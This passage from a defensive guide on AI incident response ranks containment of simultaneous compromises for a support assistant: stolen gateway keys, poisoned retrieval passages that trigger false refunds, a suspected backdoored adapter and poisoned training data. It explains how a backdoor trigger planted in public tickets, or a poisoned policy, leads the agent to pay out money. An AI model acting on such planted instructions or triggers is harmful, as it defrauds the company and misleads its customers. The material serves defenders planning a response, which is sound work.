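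In one small example, an intruder can combine four kinds of step to take over a database server. Every attack requires the same three of these, so blocking any one of the three stops them all. A response team should look for a step that every attack requires before it plans a separate fix for each finding.

The example also shows why a team shouldn't try to model everything. Each point in Jha and colleagues' graph is a possible state of the whole network, so the number of points grows very quickly. After they added two hosts and four kinds of attack step, the graph had 5,948 points and 68,364 arrows. A reach graph whose points are components is cruder, but small enough to draw on a whiteboard.

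Switching off the whole application is a single action that closes every path through it, so the smallest cut may not be the best one. The team has to subtract what each action costs the business from the harm it prevents, then divide by the time the action takes. Suppose that disabling the refund tool takes ten minutes, prevents losses of $225 an hour from the planted policy and $100 an hour from a suspected backdoor, and costs $50 an hour in extra staff work. The net benefit is $275 an hour, which divided by a sixth of an hour gives a ratio of 1,650. Filtering out the planted policy takes 15 minutes and prevents only the $225 an hour, for a ratio of 900.

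After each action, the team has to recalculate the ratios of the remaining actions. Once the refund tool is off, for example, the filter prevents only false answers, so its ratio drops. Because the actions overlap, Smith's proof no longer applies and the ranking becomes a rule of thumb, though still a sensible one, since it favours quick actions that stop a lot of harm.

An action that appears to cut every attack path can leave one open. For example, blocking outbound traffic from the gateway does not stop an attacker from using keys that were already stolen. Before counting a path as closed, someone should try to follow it from end to end with a harmless test input.

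### Steps that have to come first

Some steps have to come before others, whatever their ratios are. The most important is to remove an attacker's access before cleaning anything the attacker could poison again. The same order applies to replacing keys. Trivy's incomplete revocation left the attacker able to obtain the replacement credentials.

This applies to cleaning more than to blocking. The team can immediately switch on a search filter that blocks the suspect source, unless the attacker can change the filter, for example through malicious code on the search server. In that case, the team has to isolate the server first.

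Containment also has to preserve evidence. Reversible measures, such as disabling a tool or disconnecting a host, leave nearly all the evidence in place, so teams can take them before making forensic copies. The copy has to come first only when a measure would destroy evidence, as wiping a disk or clearing an agent's memory does. This largely reconciles CoSAI's advice to make forensic copies before containment with advice from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, to stop ongoing harm first and choose reversible measures.

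Sometimes no gentle measure is available, and the team has to weigh the harm done during copying against the value of the evidence it might preserve. If a compromise costs $225 an hour and copying takes two hours, the evidence costs $450, which is a low cost if it identifies the customers who received bad refunds. At $50,000 an hour, the team should copy only what it can in a few minutes, such as the logs and the list of running processes, and then contain the compromise. It should also record what evidence it destroyed and why, since a regulator or insurer may ask.

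The team also needs tools and logs that the attacker couldn't have changed. If the gateway is compromised, its logs may omit the attacker's requests, and its "disable refunds" setting may do nothing. It is safer to revoke the assistant's credential at the payment system and confirm there that new requests fail. Logs that the gateway sent to another machine before the attack are more trustworthy than those still on the gateway. Responders also shouldn't discuss their plans in a chat system that the stolen credentials can open.

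Once the team has marked these requirements, it can use the ratios to choose among the jobs whose prerequisites it has completed.

### CoSAI's containment measures

CoSAI's framework suggests short-term measures for any AI system: emergency prompt filters, request rate limits, access restrictions, isolation of components, and blocks on particular users or network addresses. It adds further measures for each of its five architecture patterns.

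| Architecture | CoSAI's measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Basic LLM | Validate inputs, lower the temperature, filter content | A filter can miss an unknown trigger |
| LLM with memory | Reset memory, isolate sessions, purge conversation history | Resetting and purging destroy evidence |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | Quarantine data sources, validate retrieved results | Validation may miss a plausible false claim |
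| Agent | Disable tools, tighten authorisation, check that permissions are minimal | False answers continue |
| Agent with retrieval | Combine the measures above, with attention to the interfaces between components | Gives no order for combining them |

The measures vary greatly in strength. Disabling a tool or quarantining a source removes an arrow from the reach graph. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, only makes its output more predictable. A model whose input includes an instruction to approve every refund may then approve them more consistently. The team should therefore try this last, if at all.

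None of the five rows covers malicious packages or stolen keys, although CoSAI mentions revoking keys elsewhere. The Isle of Man centre partly fills this gap with advice for each type of incident. For a supply-chain compromise, it recommends immediately disabling the suspect plug-in or integration and replacing every key it could have read. For an agent that misuses its tools, it suggests making the tools read-only or requiring approval for high-impact actions, which may keep more of the service running than disabling the tools. If the danger is in how an application displays or runs the model's output, teams should turn off that feature until they have made the output safe.

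Someone also needs the authority to take these steps. In CoSAI's sample division of duties, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer does it, the legal office advises, and the communications staff are told. A company should assign these duties and name a deputy before an incident, because waiting for a manager's approval can easily delay a ten-minute action by two hours.

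### Stopping the service, isolating a part or watching the attacker

The team can stop the whole service without understanding the attack, which is a great advantage because stopping it also closes paths through the service that nobody has found yet. But stopping it loses business and creates a false sense of safety, since it doesn't revoke a stolen key or remove malware that has moved to another host.

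Japan's AI Safety Institute argues that companies will stop AI systems too readily. Its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) proposes an "AI Incident Response System" built around two properties, observability and controllability. Observability is how well people can see what an AI system is doing and why, which they need to detect and analyse incidents. Controllability is how precisely they can limit the AI system's behaviour, which they need to contain incidents and recover from them.

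A team that can both see what the system is doing and control it can isolate the faulty part and leave the rest running. If it can see the problem but can't intervene, it can only watch the damage. A team that can intervene but has poor visibility tends to switch off more than it needs to, because it can't tell which part is at fault. If the team has neither visibility nor control, the system is effectively unmanaged.

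The AI Safety Institute gives the example of a retrieval system whose data accidentally include personal information. If the operators can't find and isolate the file, they may have to shut everything down. The institute also describes a hypothetical call-centre assistant that tells customers all returns are free after an attacker alters its list of common questions. In one outcome, returns overwhelm the warehouse and the company suspends its use of AI. In the other, monitoring detects the change and the system switches to a backup list without interrupting the service.

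The Institute recommends isolating faults at the smallest possible unit, such as one data source, one outside service or the agent's ability to write to its memory. It also recommends a separate control interface, with higher privileges, that keeps working when the AI system misbehaves. The separate interface is probably more valuable for a team facing several compromises, because a fault in the main system then can't disable the controls needed to contain it.

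A more doubtful proposal is an "AI as an Incident Judge", which would infer the cause of an incident and choose the smallest containment measure. The model would have to read logs and documents that may contain the attacker's text, so it could be vulnerable to the same kind of planted instructions as the system it protects. It could also isolate too little. The Institute presents the idea as a future direction, supported by invented scenarios rather than tests. Until someone has tested it under attack, a team would be wiser to let software suggest measures and have a person approve them.

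How much to switch off depends on how likely the team is to have missed something. Suppose a full stop costs the retailer $2,000 an hour and isolating the suspect part costs $200. The full stop is worth the extra $1,800 only if it would prevent at least that much additional harm an hour on average. If an undiscovered path could cost $20,000 an hour, a 9 per cent chance that one exists justifies the full stop. The team may be able to show that the chance is lower if it has good logs, but otherwise a full stop may be the right decision even if it later looks excessive.

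A team can also stop the service while it checks the reach graph, then restore the parts it has cleared. The retailer might bring back answers about opening hours within an hour but keep refunds off until the next day. This is less disruptive than a long shutdown and safer than guessing the right boundary at the start.

Watching an attacker before acting can reveal other ways in. If the team closes one account, an attacker who notices may switch to another that the team doesn't know about. CoSAI's framework allows for watching through "engagement" playbooks, which use deception, such as honeypots (decoy systems set up to attract intruders), to disrupt attackers or learn about them. It doesn't explain when watching is worth the harm it allows.

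Watching an attacker for six hours allows roughly six times the hourly harm, plus the risk that the attacker does something worse in the meantime. Before watching, the team should reduce the harm rate to almost nothing, for instance by sending the suspicious user's requests to a copy of the assistant whose refund tool only simulates payments. If it can't do that, it should contain the compromise. A poisoned document also keeps working after its author has lost interest, so there may be nobody to watch.

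The guidance from CoSAI, the AI Safety Institute and the Isle of Man centre includes no data from real incidents showing that one order of response limits harm better than another. The proof of Smith's rule assumes that each job's harm rate and duration are known, so it doesn't show that teams who estimate those figures during an attack do better than teams led by an experienced responder's judgement. A company could begin to find out by recording, for each incident, when the team started and finished each action and how much harm occurred in between.

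### Reporting deadlines

Someone other than the lead engineer should manage legal deadlines, separately from the technical response. CoSAI names several of the laws involved and advises companies to consult a lawyer, but it gives no time limits. The table shows the main deadlines in the laws and rules as adopted.

| Rule | Who it mainly covers | First report due | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
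| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, EU) | Organisations responsible for personal data | 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Missing details, in stages |
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Larger organisations in listed critical sectors | 24 hours after becoming aware of a significant incident | Fuller notice at 72 hours; final report a month after that notice |
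| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, EU) | Financial firms | 4 hours after classing an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | Update within 72 hours of the first report; final report a month after the latest update |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of products with digital elements | 24 hours after becoming aware of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident | Fuller notice at 72 hours, then a final report |
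| Securities and Exchange Commission rules (US) | Listed companies | Four business days after deciding that an incident is material | Amendments as facts emerge |
| Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA, US) | Health providers, insurers and their contractors | Affected people: without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery | Notice to the government, with timing that depends on the size of the breach |

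Companies should check these deadlines because the rules are changing. The Cyber Resilience Act set its reporting duties to start on 11 September 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's reporting deadline from 72 hours to 96 and limiting reports to breaches that pose a high risk. CIRCIA, a 2022 US law, provides for critical-infrastructure companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Those duties depend on a final rule from CISA, so companies need to confirm whether the rule is in force and covers them. US state laws add further deadlines.

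One incident can fall under several of these rules. If a malicious package exposes customer records at a European bank, the bank may have to report under the GDPR and DORA, and also to American authorities if its shares trade in the US. A poisoned returns policy that only causes wrongful refunds probably isn't a personal data breach under the GDPR, but the incident becomes one if the assistant also reveals another customer's details.

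Several of the reporting deadlines run from when the organisation becomes aware of the incident or classifies it, so the team should record those times as they happen. Most of these rules allow an incomplete initial report, so the team can submit one before it finishes investigating. The lead engineer can brief the legal office at fixed times, perhaps for 15 minutes every few hours, so that requests for facts don't interrupt the containment work.

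A notice to customers can reduce harm directly. If the assistant has given people dangerous advice or exposed their passwords, an early warning may stop them from following the advice or give them time to change the passwords. That notice belongs on the containment list, ranked by the harm it would prevent and the time it takes to send, even if the legal deadline for notice is weeks away.

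## A worked case with four live compromises

The company and figures in this case are invented, and the figures don't carry over from the earlier examples. The company sells kitchen equipment and runs a support assistant behind its own gateway. Other departments use the same gateway, so the gateway also holds keys to outside model providers. The assistant runs on an open model that the company fine-tuned with an adapter. It can pay refunds through a tool, and its retrieval store takes in support tickets, which anyone can submit.

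On Wednesday morning the company's only response team has four findings:

| Finding | Harm per hour | Hours to contain | Harm per hour ÷ hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. A credential stealer ran on the gateway | $3,000 | 2 | 1,500 |
| B. Poisoned passages are causing false refunds | $250 | 0.5 | 500 |
| C. The adapter may contain a backdoor | $30 | 1 | 30 |
| D. Poisoned examples are in the data for Friday's training run | None yet | 0.1 | 0 |

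The $3,000 is model usage that thieves charge to the company's accounts. To stop it, the team has to disable every credential the gateway could read and confirm that none of them still works. To stop the false refunds, it has to filter the poisoned passages out of the search. It can revert to an older adapter, and it can deal with the training data by cancelling Friday's run.

The backdoor's figure is a product of three guesses. The team thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the backdoor exists. If it does, the team expects something to trigger it about once every 20 hours, at a cost of $2,000 in refunds each time:

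0.3 × 0.05 × $2,000 = $30 an hour

Customers reach the assistant through a spare gateway with its own credentials while the team works on the infected one. Without a spare, disconnecting the gateway would take the assistant offline, which would also stop the false refunds and the backdoor.

### The order and what it saves

Smith's rule orders the findings from highest ratio to lowest, here A, B, C, D. The obvious alternative is to start with the false refunds, because they are quick to fix and customers' money is visibly going out. The table compares the two orders.

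| Finding | Order A, B, C, D | Order B, A, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| A. Stolen credentials | 2 hours × $3,000 = $6,000 | 2.5 hours × $3,000 = $7,500 |
| B. False refunds | 2.5 hours × $250 = $625 | 0.5 hours × $250 = $125 |
| C. Suspected backdoor | 3.5 hours × $30 = $105 | 3.5 hours × $30 = $105 |
| D. Training data | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $6,730 | $7,730 |

Starting with the refunds saves $500 on them but gives the thieves another half-hour, which costs $1,500.

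The training data can wait until last because the team will be finished in 3.6 hours and the training run is two days away. Still, it would be better to cancel the run just before starting work on the adapter. That delays the adapter by six minutes, at an expected cost of $3, and nobody has to remember to cancel the run at the end of a tiring day. Cancelling it before anything else would cost $328, because the harm from all the other compromises would continue for six more minutes.

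### Is $3,000 an hour realistic?

If the stolen keys cost less than $1,000 an hour, the false refunds should come first. Reported thefts have cost both more and less than that.

At the high end, Sysdig (2024), a cloud security company, describes a victim who owed $30,000 after three hours, or $10,000 an hour. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* cites Google's security researchers, who found fraudulent charges of over $100,000 in a day at some victims, or more than $4,000 an hour. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports a lower rate, based on the account of a developer at a three-person software firm. The thief ran up that bill in 48 hours, an average of about $1,700 an hour, when the firm normally spent $180 a month.

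Thieves also took a key from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that they used the key for three weeks, which works out at about $1,200 in credits an hour. METR had received the credits free, so the $600,000 is their commercial value, not money it lost. At the low end, Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports total charges ranging from a few hundred dollars to just over $1,000 for users of OpenCode, a coding tool.

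The typical theft probably costs less than these examples suggest, because large bills are more likely to make the news. The company can get a better estimate from its own usage pages than from press reports, although it may not notice the theft there if its own usage is heavy. METR said the thieves' traffic was hard to distinguish from its researchers' own.

Refunds from the providers could also change the order. iTnews reports that Amazon and Google began refunding charges after keys were stolen from customers of Railway, a hosting company, but that OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, held to its no-refund terms. The company in this case is unlikely to know on the first morning how much it will get back, but if it could recover two-thirds of its charges, the stolen keys would cost $1,000 an hour and tie with the false refunds.

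The thieves may not have started using the stolen keys yet, either. Help Net Security reported that October's LiteLLM attacker took hours to start testing stolen credentials. If the thieves stay idle for the first two and a half hours, starting with the false refunds saves $500. If they are already active, it costs $1,000. The stolen keys should therefore go first if the chance that somebody is already using them is more than one in three.

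### Splitting the biggest job

The two hours for the stolen credentials hide a better option than any change in the order of the findings. Suppose one provider key accounts for $2,500 of the $3,000 an hour. The team can disable it in the first half-hour, along with any key that opens or creates others, and spend the next hour and a half on the rest. The total for the whole case then falls from $6,730 to $2,980:

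0.5 × $2,500 + 2 × $500 + 2.5 × $250 + 3.5 × $30 = $2,980

Under Smith's rule, the team would now switch to the false refunds after the first half-hour, because the remaining credentials have a ratio of only 333. That would save another $125, but it probably isn't worth the risk that an attacker might turn one of the remaining credentials into new access. The calculations below don't split the two-hour job.

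### Switching off refunds first

The team can disable the refund tool in six minutes, which stops the losses from both the poisoned passages and the suspected backdoor. It should do this at the payment system, not through the infected gateway. Everything else then finishes six minutes later:

2.1 × $3,000 + 0.1 × ($250 + $30) = $6,328

This is $402 less than before. The tool stays off for 3.5 hours, until the team has replaced the adapter, so disabling it saves money if the outage costs less than about $115 an hour. If the only cost is $50 an hour for staff to handle refunds by hand, the company saves a net $227.

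It may be better to turn the tool back on sooner. Once the search filter is working, keeping refunds off prevents only the backdoor's estimated $30 an hour in losses. Suppose the company loses $100 for each hour without refunds. Keeping the tool off for the full 3.5 hours then saves a net $52, while restoring it after 2.5 hours, when the filter is ready, saves $122 after allowing for the extra hour of risk from the backdoor. A manager who doesn't trust the $30 estimate could reasonably accept the $70 difference and leave the tool off.

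This assumes that the response team must press the switch itself. If someone in the payments department can do it, the team can start on the stolen credentials immediately, and the saving, before costs, rises from $402 to $702.

### Why the backdoor investigation can wait

Finding out whether the backdoor is real wouldn't change the order in this system, though somebody will probably want to know before the team does anything else. If the team proved that the backdoor exists, its probability would rise from 0.3 to 1 and the harm rate would rise to $100 an hour. Replacing the adapter takes an hour, so the ratio would be 100, still far below the 500 for the false refunds.

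Spending the first hour checking whether the adapter is clean would add $3,280 to the total, because all three active compromises would continue in the meantime. If the adapter is clean, the check would save the team an hour's work at the end of the list, when little else is waiting.

Even a confirmed backdoor would overtake the false refunds only if it activated once every four hours instead of once every 20, or cost $10,000 each time instead of $2,000. The team can look into both possibilities without examining any weights. It needs to know who can get text into the model's input and what the agent's tools allow, which it should be able to find in the system's settings in a few minutes.

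### When the stolen credential can write to the store

Now suppose one of the credentials on the gateway grants write access to the retrieval store. An attacker who has it can put poisoned passages back as fast as the team removes them.

Microsoft (2026) investigated a similar attack. The attacker ran commands on a LiteLLM gateway, found the database address and password in its settings, and used them to copy provider keys and model settings. Microsoft doesn't report that the attacker planted any records. A stolen credential can also write to the database if the company gave it that permission, so the team should check before relying on the store.

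The team can contain the store with the filter at any time, but cleaning it has to wait until they have revoked the credential. If cleaning takes four hours, doing it first would let the thieves run up another $12,000.

The filter also has to be stricter than usual, because someone with write access could label a planted passage as official company policy. Blocking recent public tickets would be enough only against an outsider. Until the revocation is complete, it is safer for the assistant to search a read-only copy of the store made before the theft and kept where the stolen credential can't reach it. The assistant will miss this week's policy changes, which is acceptable for a few hours. Afterwards, the team has to treat everything that entered the live store between the theft and the revocation as suspect, however it is labelled.

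Replacement credentials can also be stolen if a team enters them into a system that is still compromised. In another of Microsoft's cases, an attacker altered RAGFlow, a program for running retrieval systems, so that it would send the attacker any provider key a user entered later.

### With a pinned gateway

Suppose the credential stealer was the one in LiteLLM 1.107.0, but the company had pinned its gateway by digest to the previous release, so the malware never ran there. Once the team has confirmed the digest on the running gateway, finding A drops off the list and the false refunds move to the top:

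0.5 × $250 + 1.5 × $30 = $170

One line in a deployment file has cut the expected loss by 97 per cent, far more than any reordering could. The dependency has gone too, because no stolen credential can write to the store. The team can start cleaning once it has paused the ticket feed and finished the more urgent jobs.

Disabling refunds first is still worth considering, but only for a short time. If the team turns the refund tool off while it sets up the filter and turns it back on as soon as the filter is ready, it saves $112 and goes half an hour without refunds. This is worthwhile unless the interruption costs more than about $224 an hour.

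### With a more powerful agent

Return to the infected gateway, but give the assistant wider powers. Besides paying refunds, it can now change customers' account details and issue store credit. An attacker who knows the backdoor's trigger can put it in a public ticket, which the assistant will read. The team now expects an activation every two hours, at a cost of $20,000 each time:

0.3 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $3,000 an hour

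The suspected backdoor now does as much expected harm as the stolen credentials and takes half as long to contain, so it goes first. The order C, A, B, D costs $12,875, compared with $17,125 for the original order.

A team could do better still by disabling all the agent's tools, which takes six minutes if one switch controls them. That stops the losses from both the backdoor and the false refunds, and the total falls to $6,625. The assistant would be of limited use for the next 3.5 hours, but disabling the tools is still the better choice unless that costs nearly $1,800 an hour. With the tools off, the stolen credentials are again the most urgent of the remaining jobs.

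If the company can't disable the tools, the order of work depends on whether the backdoor is real. The backdoor should come before the stolen credentials only if the chance that it exists is above 15 per cent, and the team's guess of 30 per cent isn't far from that. A conclusive check would be worth doing first if it took less than about 22 minutes. Testing the model's behaviour won't settle the question that quickly, but comparing the adapter's digest with a known good one might, if the team suspects only that somebody swapped the file.

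### Which guesses decide the order

In a real incident, some of these inputs would come from logs and the others would be guesses. The table uses the original case, in which the two-hour job is not split and the refund tool is on, and shows how much each input would have to change on its own to alter the order of fixes.

| Input | Figure used | When the order changes | Where to get a better figure |
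|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the stolen credentials | $3,000 an hour | Below $1,000, false refunds go first | Providers' usage pages |
| Time to disable them | 2 hours | Above 6 hours, false refunds go first | A rehearsal |
| Cost of the false refunds | $250 an hour | Above $750, they go first | Refund and retrieval logs |
| Time to set up the filter | 30 minutes | Below 10 minutes, false refunds go first | The search engineer |
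| Chance that the backdoor is real | 0.3 | Never | Seldom available quickly |
| Activations of a real backdoor | 0.05 an hour | Above about 0.83, it passes the false refunds | A list of who can supply input |
| Loss per activation | $2,000 | Above about $33,000, it passes the false refunds | Limits on the agent's tools |
| Start of the training run | Friday | Less than 3.6 hours away, cancelling it moves up | The job schedule |

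The choice between the stolen credentials and the false refunds is the least certain. A threefold error in any one of the first four inputs would reverse it. Two smaller errors in opposite directions would also reverse it, for example if the thieves cost the company a little over half the estimate and the false refunds cost a little under twice their estimate.

The 30-minute figure for the filter is probably the least reliable of those four, because many search systems need much less time. If the filter takes six minutes, setting it up before dealing with the credentials saves $200. Before starting, the team should ask the search engineer how long the filter will take.

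In the original system, the order stays the same whatever probability the company assigns to the backdoor being real, though that estimate will probably cause the most argument. The backdoor moved from near the bottom of the list to the top because outsiders could deliver its trigger and the agent could do more damage, which together multiplied its harm rate by 100. The company can establish whether outsiders can deliver a trigger to its own assistant, and how much damage the assistant can do, before any incident, when it isn't losing $3,000 an hour.
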